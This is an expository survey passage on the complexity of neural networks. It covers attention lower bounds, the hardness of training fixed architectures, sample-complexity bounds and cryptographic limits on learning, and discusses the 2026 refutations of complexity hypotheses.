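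They also acknowledge that the theory concerns the worst case, so a parallel algorithm might still solve most instances that occur in practice, and that an approximate answer might be good enough and easier to parallelise. A fixed-depth transformer can also fail at a task that isn't inherently serial. For example, finding paths in a graph is probably too hard for fixed depth, but $\log n$ layers are enough.

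### The quadratic cost of attention

Attention has the opposite problem to the chain: its waiting time is short, but its total work grows with the square of the input length. Each token has a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The output for token $i$ is

$$\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_i \cdot k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{q_i \cdot k_j}},$$

so a key with a higher score $q_i \cdot k_j$ gets more weight. With 1,000 tokens there are a million scores, and with 100,000 tokens there are ten billion.

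If the weights were the scores instead of their exponentials, the numerator would be $q_i \cdot \sum_j k_j v_j$. The sum over $j$ would be the same for every query, so the total work would be proportional to $n$. A polynomial of the scores can be split up in a similar way, with more terms. Over a short range of scores, a low-degree polynomial approximates the exponential well.

In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song determined when attention can be approximated quickly, for vectors with on the order of $\log n$ coordinates and scores divided by the number of coordinates. If all coordinates are much smaller than $\sqrt{\log n}$, an algorithm can approximate attention very accurately in nearly linear time. If they can be of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) implies that no algorithm can achieve this accuracy in time $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$.

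The lower bound relies on the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists, each containing $n$ bit vectors, the task is to decide whether some vector in the first list and some vector in the second have no position where both are 1. For example, 1010 and 0101 are orthogonal. The orthogonal vectors conjecture is that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a constant $c$ such that no algorithm solves the problem in time $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ for vectors with $c \log n$ coordinates.

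A simple reduction shows why fast attention would refute the conjecture:

1. Use the first list as queries and the negatives of the second list as keys, and multiply all scores by $\beta = 4 \ln n$. An orthogonal pair has a score of 0, and any other pair has a score of at most $-\beta$.
2. Add one reference key that has a score of $-\beta/2$ with every query, which takes one extra coordinate. Give it the value 1 and give all the other keys the value 0.
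3. Run attention once. If a query has an orthogonal partner, that partner outweighs the reference key and the output is below $1/n^2$. If it has none, the reference key dominates and the output is at least $n/(n+1)$.

For $n = 1{,}000$, the output is below one millionth in the first case and above 0.999 in the second. This version needs scores of order $(\log n)^2$, while Alman and Song's stronger proof needs only order $\log n$.

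In 2024, Alman and Hantao Yu extended the lower bound from attention to its possible replacements. They considered finding the most similar pair of documents in a collection. A transformer can do this, but under the same kind of assumption, no algorithm can do it in time $n^{2-\varepsilon}$. Any model that runs within that time, whatever its architecture, must therefore fail on some collections.

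### What remains of the lower bounds after October 2026

SETH is now known to be false, but the lower bounds on attention still follow from the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which remains open according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026). The best known algorithm for vectors with $c \log n$ coordinates takes time $n^{2-1/O(\log c)}$, so its exponent approaches 2 as $c$ grows.

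The conjecture has lost its main support, though, which was SETH. Ryan Williams showed in 2005 that SETH implies the conjecture. His reduction splits the $N$ variables of a formula into two halves and turns each assignment to either half into a vector with one coordinate per clause, which is 1 if the assignment fails to satisfy that clause and 0 otherwise. Two vectors, one from each half, are orthogonal exactly when the two assignments together satisfy every clause. Each half gives $n = 2^{N/2}$ vectors, so solving orthogonal vectors in time $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ would solve satisfiability in about $2^{(1-\varepsilon/2)N}$ steps. The reduction works only in this direction, so the new satisfiability algorithms don't give a faster algorithm for orthogonal vectors.

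In November 2026, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted another hypothesis that had implied that orthogonal vectors is hard, in this case when the vectors have more coordinates. The Hyperclique Hypothesis concerns a network of $n$ points whose links each join $h \ge 3$ points. Under the hypothesis, no algorithm can find $k$ points such that every $h$ of them form a link much faster than by trying all groups of $k$ points. The paper gives a faster algorithm, which takes time $n^{3.99999}$ instead of $n^4$ for four points and links of three.

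Brunner and colleagues list the version of SETH for clauses of unlimited length as still open. If it holds, Williams's reduction rules out algorithms for orthogonal vectors that take time $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ times a polynomial in the number of coordinates, and therefore also attention algorithms with such a running time. This result doesn't cover the case of only $c \log n$ coordinates.

Chukhin proves an unconditional lower bound for constant-depth circuits of AND and OR gates. Such circuits need at least $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ gates to solve orthogonal vectors when the number of coordinates is a sufficiently large power of $\log n$. But these circuits are much weaker than threshold circuits and need exponentially many gates even to compute parity, so the result doesn't rule out a fast attention algorithm on an ordinary computer.

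Attention can be computed in less than quadratic time when the number of coordinates $d$ is fixed. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) reduces the exponent of the running time from $2 - 1/d$ to $2 - 2/(\lfloor d/2 \rfloor + 1)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Only keys with scores close to the highest one matter, since a key whose score is 20 below the maximum gets about two billionths of the top key's weight. The algorithm uses geometry to find the important keys and add up their contributions without checking every query-key pair.

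| Coordinates | Earlier exponent | Huang and Chen's exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 1.875 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 1.984 | 1.939 |

They also show that attention is at least as hard as finding, for each query, the largest inner product with any key. A better exponent for attention with four or more coordinates would therefore also improve on the best known algorithms for that older problem. With 64 coordinates, a common size in practice, the new exponent would reduce the time for a million tokens by a factor of only about 2.3, even before counting the logarithmic factors and the constants that depend on $d$.

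## Fitting the weights of a fixed network to data

Running a network only requires computing each unit's output in turn, but finding its weights can take far longer. In the basic training problem, we are given a fixed architecture (the units and their connections) and a list of labelled points, and we must decide whether some choice of weights makes the network give every point its label.

To fit a single threshold unit, the weights and threshold must satisfy one linear inequality for each data point. If the point (2, 3) has label 1, the inequality is $2w_1 + 3w_2 \ge t$, and if it has label 0, the inequality is $2w_1 + 3w_2 < t$. Linear programming can find weights and a threshold that satisfy all the inequalities, or show that none exist, in polynomial time. With two more units in the network, deciding whether suitable weights exist is NP-complete.

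### Blum and Rivest's proof for three units

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1992), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with two hidden threshold units that read $n$ input bits and an output threshold unit that reads only the two hidden outputs. They reduced set splitting to training this network. In set splitting, we are given a list of subsets of $n$ elements and must divide the elements into two groups so that no listed subset lies entirely in one group. The problem is NP-complete even if no subset has more than three members.

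The reduction turns the list into labelled points:

- The point with all bits 0 gets label 1.
- For each element, the point with a single 1 in that element's position gets label 0.
- For each subset, the point with a 1 in the position of every member gets label 1.

Suppose first that the output unit computes the AND of the hidden units. Each element's point has label 0, so at least one hidden unit must output 0 on it. The element goes in group 1 if the first hidden unit does so, and in group 2 otherwise. Suppose some subset $\{i, j, k\}$ lies entirely in one group. The corresponding hidden unit has a threshold $t \le 0$, because it outputs 1 on the all-zero point. It outputs 0 on the three elements' points, so $w_i$, $w_j$ and $w_k$ are all below $t$. Their sum is below $3t$, which is at most $t$, so the unit also outputs 0 on the subset's point. This contradicts that point's label of 1,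 so weights that fit the data give a valid split.

Conversely, any valid split gives weights that fit. Each hidden unit has a threshold of −1/2 and puts a weight of −1 on the elements of its own group and $n$ on all other elements. It outputs 0 on the points for its own elements. Every subset has a member outside the group, whose weight of $n$ outweighs the −1 weights combined, so the unit outputs 1 on the point for every subset.

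For example, with three elements and the subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the groups {1, 3} and {2} are a valid split, and the two cuts are $-x_1 + 3x_2 - x_3 \ge -1/2$ and $3x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 \ge -1/2$. If we add the subset {1, 3}, no split works, because two of the three elements must share a group and every pair is now a subset. The training set then labels every three-bit string except 111 with the opposite of its parity, and no weights fit these labels when the output node is an AND.

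The output unit could also compute an OR. (It can't compute XOR, and negating a hidden unit only gives another linear cut.) To rule out an OR, Blum and Rivest add three input bits and six points whose other bits are all 0. On the new bits, 101 and 011 have label 1, while 100, 010, 001 and 111 have label 0. The all-zero point already has label 1. With an OR, one hidden unit would have to output 1 on at least two of the three points with label 1 and 0 on all four points with label 0. But 101 and 011 have the same midpoint as 001 and 111, so no linear cut separates the first pair from the second. The other two pairs of points with label 1 fail in the same way. An AND can still fit the new points.

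The training problem is also in NP, because threshold units on bits can always use weights that are fairly short to write down, and given weights can be checked quickly. The problem stays hard with any larger fixed number of hidden units. *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) mentions a similar reduction from colouring a graph with $k$ colours. In the encoding above, the elements become the graph's vertices, the subsets become its edges, and each of $k$ hidden units handles the vertices of one colour.

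### ReLU units and the search for active points

With ReLU units, the labels can be any real numbers, and training usually means minimising the squared error. Finding a perfect fit for a single ReLU unit is still a linear programming problem. But finding the best fit when no perfect one exists is NP-hard even for one unit, according to the survey of known results in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026).

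The hard part is deciding on which points the ReLU unit should be active. Given that choice, the unit computes a weighted sum on those points and 0 on the rest, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find the best weights by solving a least-squares problem with linear constraints. In 2018, Raman Arora, Amitabh Basu and colleagues used this to find optimal weights for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Since $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(3z)$, the size of each output weight can be absorbed into the unit's input weights, so the output weight only needs to be $1$ or $-1$. Their algorithm tries every combination of these signs and every way of dividing the points with hyperplanes.

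Trying every combination of ways the hidden units can divide the data takes time $|D|^{O(wn)}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, $w$ is the number of hidden units and $D$ is the set of data points. A line can divide 1,000 points in a plane in about a million ways, so three hidden units give about $10^{18}$ combinations. With ten inputs, a single unit can divide 1,000 points in about $5 \times 10^{23}$ ways.

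The running time is polynomial if both $n$ and $w$ are fixed, but fixing only one of them is not enough. Vincent Froese and Christoph Hertrich proved in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) that two inputs are enough for NP-hardness when the number of hidden units can grow. The table summarises what is known for one hidden layer of ReLU units:

| Inputs | Hidden units | Outputs | Exact training |
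|---|---|---|---|
| fixed | fixed | one | polynomial time |
| any number | one | one | NP-hard |
| two | any number | one | NP-hard |
| two | any number | two | complete for the existential theory of the reals |

### The existential theory of the reals

The second output in the last row changes the problem because each hidden unit then has two outgoing weights. Moving one of them into the input weights leaves the other unknown, so the second output contains products of unknown weights.

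The existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ) is the class of problems that reduce in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. A problem is ∃ℝ-complete if it is in this class and every other problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time. ∃ℝ contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. One obstacle to proving that ∃ℝ lies in NP is that a solution may have infinitely many digits. For example, $xy = 1$ and $x = y + y$ together force $x$ to be $\sqrt2$ or $-\sqrt2$. Deciding whether a system has a solution is ∃ℝ-complete even when every equation has the form $x + y = z$ or $xy = 1$ and every variable must lie between 1/2 and 2.

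Products of this kind appear in very simple networks. If an input of 1 passes through a connection with weight $u$ and then one with weight $v$, the output is $uv$, so fitting a label of 1 exactly requires $uv = 1$. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Mikkel Abrahamsen, Linda Kleist and Tillmann Miltzow, 2021) proves that training is ∃ℝ-complete even for units that output their weighted sums unchanged.

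Their networks leave out some of the connections between layers, and their result depends on this. If every unit in a linear network is connected to every unit in the next layer, the layers multiply into a single matrix. The only constraint on this matrix is a rank limit set by the narrowest layer, so a standard regression formula gives the best fit. In *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022), Daniel Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues extended the result to fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, two inputs and two outputs.

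*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) traces the extra difficulty to the multiplication of unknowns. It studies verification, the problem of deciding whether a network can produce an output that violates a given specification. If the weights are fixed and the input is unknown, every weighted sum is linear in the unknowns once we have guessed which ReLU units are active. Verification is then in NP, and for networks of linear units it is in P. If the weights can also vary within given ranges, unknown weights multiply unknown values, and verification becomes ∃ℝ-complete even for linear units, and even if every range is very narrow.

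Wurm concludes that training is ∃ℝ-complete because the network multiplies weights by activations, not because of optimisation. This explains why two outputs are harder than one in the table above. But multiplication is not sufficient, since fully connected linear networks also multiply their weights and are easy to train. The products must also constrain one another enough to encode a system of equations.

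### Finding the smallest network

A fast way to find the smallest network that fits some data would also solve the fitting problem, because we could check whether the minimum is at most two hidden units. Lee (2026), in *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, proves that finding the smallest network is still NP-hard when the target is a known function instead of a list of points. Given a ReLU network and an error tolerance in an $L^p$ norm over the whole input space, the task is to find the fewest hidden units that a network with two hidden layers needs to approximate the given network within that tolerance.

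The proof uses functions that equal 1 on a polytope and fall to 0 around it. With one input, for example,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)\big)$$

is 1 between 0 and 1, and 0 below −1 and above 2. It uses two units in the first hidden layer and one in the second. With $d$ inputs, the simplest polytope has $d+1$ faces, so the smallest function of this kind needs $d+2$ units. A network with at most $d$ units per layer cannot produce any function with a finite $L^p$ norm except zero, much as a narrow network cannot enclose a bounded region.

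Lee turns a 3-SAT formula into a target that the zero function approximates within the tolerance exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The smallest network that meets the tolerance has no hidden units if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least $d+2$ if it is satisfiable. This holds for any fixed number of inputs, including one.

The result therefore shows that it is hard to tell whether a given network computes almost nothing. This is a narrower problem than designing a compact network for a function we already understand. Lee uses the theorem to justify heuristics and approximation. But unless P equals NP, the gap between 0 and $d+2$ also rules out polynomial-time algorithms guaranteed to come within any constant factor of the minimum, since such an algorithm would have to answer 0 exactly when the minimum is 0.

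### Running-time bounds after the refutation of ETH

None of the hardness results so far in this section assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), so its refutation does not affect them. ETH was needed for more precise lower bounds on running time. In 2022 Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier used it to show that the exhaustive search for a single ReLU unit is essentially optimal. Their result rules out, for example, any algorithm that runs in time $2^n \cdot |D|^{o(n)}$.

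A slightly weaker bound follows from the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Brunner and colleagues propose as a replacement for ETH. The argument uses the same two reductions. The first resembles the earlier reduction from 3-SAT to finding mutual friends, but it splits the $m$ clauses into $k$ groups and creates one person for each way of satisfying all the clauses in a group. The task is then to find $k$ mutual friends. The second turns this search into training one ReLU unit whose number of inputs is proportional to $k$.

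Let $k$ be $\sqrt m$. Each group can be satisfied in at most $7^{\sqrt m}$ ways, so $|D|$ is at most $2^{O(\sqrt m)}$. An algorithm that trained the unit in time $2^n \cdot |D|^{O(n^{1-\varepsilon})}$ would then solve 3-SAT in time $2^{O(m^{1-\varepsilon/2})}$, contradicting the Satisfiability Hypothesis. This hypothesis thus rules out exponents of order $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ on $|D|$, while ETH rules out all exponents that grow more slowly than $n$.

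Bounds on learning from random examples depended on ETH in a similar way. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) concerns families of classifiers that an algorithm can learn from few examples in exponential time, and gives three versions of its lower bound:

- If NP differs from RP, a randomised counterpart of P, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn a certain family to a fixed accuracy from $O(\log n)$ examples. The refutation doesn't affect this version.
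- Under the randomised form of ETH, no algorithm can do so in time $2^{\delta n}$ from $\delta n$ examples, for some constant $\delta > 0$. This version has lost its support.
- A similar bound follows if some problem that a nondeterministic algorithm solves in $p(n)$ steps needs $2^{\Omega(p(n))}$ steps without guessing.

The new algorithms also refute the last assumption, at least for the standard multitape Turing machine, even though it doesn't mention 3-SAT. Computational Complexity reports Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that such a machine can replace $T$ nondeterministic steps with $2^{O(T(\log\log T)^3/\sqrt{\log T})}$ deterministic ones, so the exponent grows more slowly than $T$.

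Some learning bounds need much less than ETH. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026), published three months before the refutation, assumes randomised ETH to prove that learning formulas made of AND and OR takes more than polynomial time, even if the learner can output a polynomially larger circuit of the same gates. The bound is only quasipolynomial, meaning the exponent is a power of $\log n$, so a weaker hypothesis may be enough, depending on how much the reduction enlarges the formula. Bounds based on lattice problems, as in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026), don't use ETH.

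Xiaoyu Li's *What does the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis mean for learning theory?* (October 2026) proposes a family of hypotheses to replace the Exponential Time Hypothesis. As Brunner and colleagues describe it, each hypothesis is that, for a fixed constant $c > 0$, no randomised algorithm decides the satisfiability of formulas of length $L$ in time $2^{L/(\log L)^c}$. Li notes that the hypothesis is false for $c$ below 1/2, because the new algorithms take time $2^{O(L/\sqrt{\log L})}$. It remains open for $c$ of 1/2 or more.

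Li's version would preserve more of the old bounds than the Satisfiability Hypothesis, since $L/(\log L)^c$ eventually exceeds $L^{1-\varepsilon}$ for every $\varepsilon > 0$. If a reduction lengthens its input by only a constant factor, a lower bound of $2^{\delta n}$ under ETH would become roughly $2^{n/(\log n)^c}$. But the new algorithms come close to the boundary at $c = 1/2$, so a modest improvement could refute the hypothesis for more values of $c$.

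### Why larger networks are easier to fit

People routinely train networks successfully despite these results. The hardness proofs concern the worst case, and their networks have barely enough units for the data. In Blum and Rivest's reduction, fitting two hidden units to 100 elements involves a difficult search for a way to split the elements into two groups. With 100 hidden units, no search is needed, because each element can have its own group. Unit $i$ puts a weight of −1 on bit $i$ and 100 on the others, with a threshold of −1/2, and the output unit computes the AND. This fits the element and subset points whenever every subset has at least two members.

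Livni and colleagues give a more general argument. They consider a network whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, and they fix all the weights up to that layer at random values. Only the output weights are left to fit, and the output is linear in them, so finding the best fit is a convex problem, which is easy to solve. With smooth nonlinear units such as sigmoids, random weights almost always give the training examples linearly independent vectors of hidden outputs, so for any set of labels, some choice of output weights fits them exactly.

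For example, let the inputs 0, 1 and 2 have the labels 0, 1 and 0, and let the hidden units be $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, with output weights $a$, $b$ and $c$. The three examples give three equations:

- $a = 0$
- $2a + b = 1$
- $3a + 2b + c = 0$

The solution is $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = -2$. A set of $m$ examples gives $m$ equations, which Gaussian elimination solves in about $m^3$ steps.

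Extra units can also remove the products that make training ∃ℝ-complete. Brand and colleagues copy each hidden ReLU unit that has several outgoing connections, so that each copy has only one. The enlarged network has the same depth and can compute everything the original could. The sizes of the later weights can be moved back into the first layer, so all weights beyond that layer can be set to 1 or −1. For any fixed architecture, an algorithm can then find the best weights for the enlarged network in polynomial time.

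This algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest because its running time is $|D|^{O(nw2^w)}$, where $w$ is the number of units in the enlarged network. For a fully connected network with three hidden layers of ten units and one output, the first layer grows to 1,000 units and the second to 100, so $w$ is 1,111.

Ordinary training adjusts all the weights by gradient descent, which Livni and colleagues' argument doesn't describe. In 2018 Simon Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent also reaches zero training error if a single hidden layer of ReLU units is wide enough. The width their proof requires grows like the sixth power of the number of examples $N$, with further factors that depend on how similar the inputs are. In a network this wide, each hidden unit's weights need to move only slightly, so few units switch between active and inactive. The output is then almost linear in the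 changes to the weights, which makes the problem nearly convex.

For 1,000 examples, $N^6$ is $10^{18}$ units, far more than anyone uses. Samet Oymak and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi later reduced the requirement to roughly $N^2$ parameters for suitably spread-out data, or about a million in this case. That is still far more than the roughly $N$ weights in Baum's construction, and practical networks often succeed with fewer than $N^2$.

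### A perfect fit and new points

An exact fit is little evidence of accuracy on new points, as with the chains that can memorise any sample. In the example with three ReLU units, the labels are the parities of 0, 1 and 2. The fitted network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, which is −1 at $x = 3$, where the parity is 1. Livni and colleagues warn that networks large enough for their argument will overfit, matching the training examples but doing badly on new ones.

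In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image classifiers can also fit arbitrary labels. They trained the same network on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, once with the correct labels and once with random ones. It fitted the training labels perfectly both times. It classified 85 to 90 per cent of new photographs correctly after training on the correct labels, but after training on the random ones it managed only about 10 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

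*The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recounts that theorists were then trying to explain the accuracy of deep networks by extending statistical learning theory. Zhang and colleagues' result shows that no explanation can rely only on the range of labellings a network can fit, because that range was the same in both experiments. The difference in accuracy must also depend on the data and on which weights the training method finds among the many that fit.

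## Limits on every learner, from samples and from cryptography

The range of labellings a network can fit determines how many examples a learner needs when it has no prior information about the data, though it doesn't explain the network's accuracy on photographs. The standard measure of this range is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way.

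A single threshold unit with two inputs has VC dimension 3. It can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but any four points have a labelling it cannot produce. If one point lies in the convex hull of the other three, the unit cannot give that point one label and the other three the opposite label. Otherwise, the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, and the unit cannot give one label to one pair of opposite corners and the other label to the other pair, as XOR requires. With $n$ inputs, the VC dimension is $n+1$.

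### How many examples a network needs

The counting argument used earlier for circuits also limits the VC dimension of a network of threshold units. A unit with $m$ weights can divide $N$ points in roughly $N^m$ ways, so a network with $W$ weights in total can label them in roughly $N^W$ ways. To produce all $2^N$ labellings, the network needs $W \log_2 N \ge N$. With 1,000 weights, $N$ can be at most about 13,700. Livni and colleagues note that the VC dimension is proportional to the number of connections, up to logarithmic factors.

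Depth matters more for ReLU networks. Peter Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2019 that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers is at most of order $WL \log W$, and that some networks come close to this bound. The memorising network described earlier can fit $N$ points with only about $\sqrt N$ weights because it also has about $\sqrt N$ layers.

If each weight has a fixed number of bits, we can calculate a sufficient number of examples directly. A classifier with error above $\varepsilon$ agrees with $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is below $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If the family contains $H$ classifiers, the probability that any bad one fits all the examples is at most $He^{-\varepsilon m}$. This is below $\delta$ once

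$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln H + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

A network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has at most $2^{32000}$ settings, so about 2.2 million examples are enough for 99 per cent accuracy with 95 per cent confidence, provided the learner finds weights that fit every example.

No learner can do much better on every distribution. Suppose a family has VC dimension $D$, and the inputs are drawn uniformly from $D$ points that it can label in every way. If the true labels are random, a learner that has seen $D/2$ examples can only guess the labels of the points it hasn't seen, which are at least half of the $D$ points, so its expected error is at least 1/4. The network that Maiorov and Pinkus designed has few units but an infinite VC dimension, so no fixed number of examples is enough to learn it on every distribution.

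### Recovering a function at every point

These bounds concern the probability of an error. In 2021, Philipp Grohs and Felix Voigtlaender showed that guaranteeing a small error at every input can take far more examples. They studied functions of $d$ inputs that networks with $N$ weights can approximate with a largest error of about $N^{-\alpha}$. No matter how large $\alpha$ is, no method that uses the function's values at $m$ points can guarantee a largest error that shrinks faster than about $m^{-1/d}$.

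Grohs and Voigtlaender call this the "theory-to-practice gap". With 20 inputs, halving the guaranteed error takes about a million times as many samples, but if $\alpha$ is 2, halving the approximation error takes only 1.4 times as many weights.

A small bump shows why. For a point $a$ in the 20-dimensional unit cube, let

$$f_a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.1 - |x_1 - a_1| - \dots - |x_{20} - a_{20}|\big).$$

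A network with 41 hidden units computes this function, using 40 units for the absolute values and one for the outer ReLU. The function is 0.1 at $a$ and 0 outside a small diamond around $a$. If we allow five positions for $a$ along each axis, we get $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, non-overlapping diamonds.

Suppose a learner samples fewer points than this and gets the value 0 every time. Then at least one diamond contains no sample, so the target could be zero everywhere or have a bump there. Whatever value the learner predicts at that diamond's centre, it is wrong by at least 0.05 for one of these two targets. This is true even if the learner chooses where to sample.

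*Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) proves that the number of samples needed to keep the largest error small grows exponentially with both the input dimension and the network's depth. Depth matters because each layer can make the function steeper. A bump that is twice as steep can have the same height and half the width, so in 20 dimensions there is room for about a million times as many positions.

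The average error is much easier to control, because each diamond fills only about $4 \times 10^{-33}$ of the cube and missing one adds almost nothing to the average. For an error of $\varepsilon$ in the $L^p$ norm, the bump argument requires only on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^{dp/(d+p)}$ samples when $d$ is fixed. The exponent never exceeds $p$, and for $p = 2$ and $d = 20$ it is about 1.8.

### Why hard fitting problems do not settle the matter

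For average error, the main obstacle is usually the time it takes to find a good classifier, rather than the number of examples. Even the family of all polynomial-size circuits needs only polynomially many examples, according to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025).

Fitting a fixed architecture is NP-hard, but a learner doesn't have to use the target's own architecture. A learner that must use it is called proper, and one that can output any efficient predictor is called improper. For example, proper learning of an OR of three conjunctions, such as "($a$ and $b$) or ($c$ and $d$) or ($e$ and $f$)", is hard unless NP equals RP.

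An improper learner can use the fact that every such formula can also be written as an AND of clauses with three entries each. With 100 variables, there are about 8 million possible clauses. The learner starts with all of them and deletes every clause that is false on an example labelled 1. The AND of the remaining clauses fits all the examples.

A limit on every learner therefore has to rule out every kind of predictor. It also requires an unproved assumption, because if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find a small circuit that fits the data.

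### Pseudorandom functions and decryption

Valiant pointed out in 1984 that the pseudorandom functions described earlier give such a limit. They have small circuits, but a successful learner could tell them apart from random functions without the secret key. After training on some of an unknown function's values, the learner would predict most of the values on new inputs correctly if the function were pseudorandom, but only about half if it were random.

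With 128-bit keys there are $2^{128}$ such functions, so by the formula above about 9,200 examples are enough for 99 per cent accuracy, and the difficulty is entirely computational.

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert on a random input. If they exist, so do pseudorandom functions. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also uses the assumption that one-way functions exist, to show that it is hard to learn step-by-step computations from their final answers alone.

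This argument applies even to threshold networks of constant depth. Naor and Reingold's functions need only five layers of majority units, and they are secure if factoring certain large integers is hard. In that case, no efficient algorithm can learn these networks, even if the inputs are uniformly random and the learner can request the label of any input.

Michael Kearns and Valiant instead used public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the owner of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can encrypt her own messages to collect as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she likes. These pairs are labelled examples of the decryption function. If she could learn that function, she could read other people's messages.

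In one version of the RSA cryptosystem, the public key is a product $N$ of two secret primes. Encryption turns $x$ into $x^3 \bmod N$, the remainder of $x^3$ after division by $N$, and decryption raises the result to a secret power modulo $N$. With the primes 5 and 11, $N$ is 55 and the secret power is 27. The message 2 is encrypted as 8, and decryption recovers it because $8^{27} \bmod 55 = 2$.

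Computing such a power seems to need a deep circuit, because the usual method squares a number again and again. Kearns and Valiant therefore gave the repeated squares to the network as additional inputs. For the ciphertext 8, these inputs are:

| Power of 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder modulo 55 | 8 | 9 | 26 | 16 | 36 |

Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, the network only has to multiply 36, 16, 9 and 8 and take the remainder, which is 2. Threshold circuits of constant depth can do this for numbers of any length. The additional inputs do not help the eavesdropper, who could have computed them herself. She still does not know the secret choice of which ones to multiply. Learning constant-depth threshold circuits is therefore as hard as breaking the cipher.

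### Polytopes and short chains

Lattice-based encryption extends these results to networks with one hidden layer. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of given vectors, and finding its shortest nonzero vector appears to be hard in high dimensions. Adam Klivans and Alexander Sherstov showed in 2009 that decryption in two lattice cryptosystems amounts to checking polynomially many quadratic inequalities. These inequalities become linear if the products $x_i x_j$ are given as extra inputs.

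Each linear inequality describes a halfspace, the region on one side of a hyperplane. The decryption function is therefore an intersection of halfspaces, or a polytope. Klivans and Sherstov concluded that if a version of the shortest vector problem is hard, then for any constant $c > 0$, no efficient algorithm can learn intersections of $n^c$ halfspaces on $n$ bits. The labels in this result contain no noise, but the inputs follow the distribution of the encrypted messages.

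Rojas's width-one chain can test a polytope with as few units as a network with one hidden layer, so the hardness result also applies to his chains, even those of polynomial length that test a single polytope. The result holds even if the learner may output some other kind of network.

Other proofs need fewer halfspaces but make different assumptions. A 2014 proof covered any number of halfspaces that grows with $n$, however slowly, but Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer soon refuted its assumption about random constraint problems. In 2021 Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi proved a similar result by assuming that certain pseudorandom generators exist in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits.

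### Two hidden layers without noise

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, showed that networks with two hidden layers of ReLU units are hard to learn even when every label is exact and the inputs are Gaussian, meaning that their coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution. The earlier results left open whether Gaussian inputs make learning easier, because they all allow inputs with a structure chosen to make learning hard, or at least inputs that are bits.

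Their proof refines a method that Daniely and Vardi had used for three hidden layers. It starts with a function $f$ on bit strings that is hard to learn and has values between 0 and 1. The sign of each Gaussian coordinate of an input $z$ supplies one bit. A ReLU network with moderate weights can only approximate the sign with a steep ramp, so it computes something meaningless when a coordinate is on the ramp. To deal with this, Daniely and Vardi use the target

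$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f(\text{approximate signs of } z) - \mathrm{bad}(z)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{bad}(z)$ is 0 if no coordinate is on a ramp and large otherwise. With 100 inputs and ramps 0.01 wide, about two thirds of all inputs have no coordinate on a ramp.

An algorithm that learned such networks could also learn $f$, because we can turn each example of $f$ into a Gaussian example of the ReLU network. Given a bit string $x$ and its label $f(x)$, we draw a random magnitude for each coordinate and give it the sign that the bit specifies. The resulting vector $z$ is the new input. Its label is $\mathrm{ReLU}(f(x) - \mathrm{bad}(z))$, which we can compute because we know both $f(x)$ and the function $\mathrm{bad}$.

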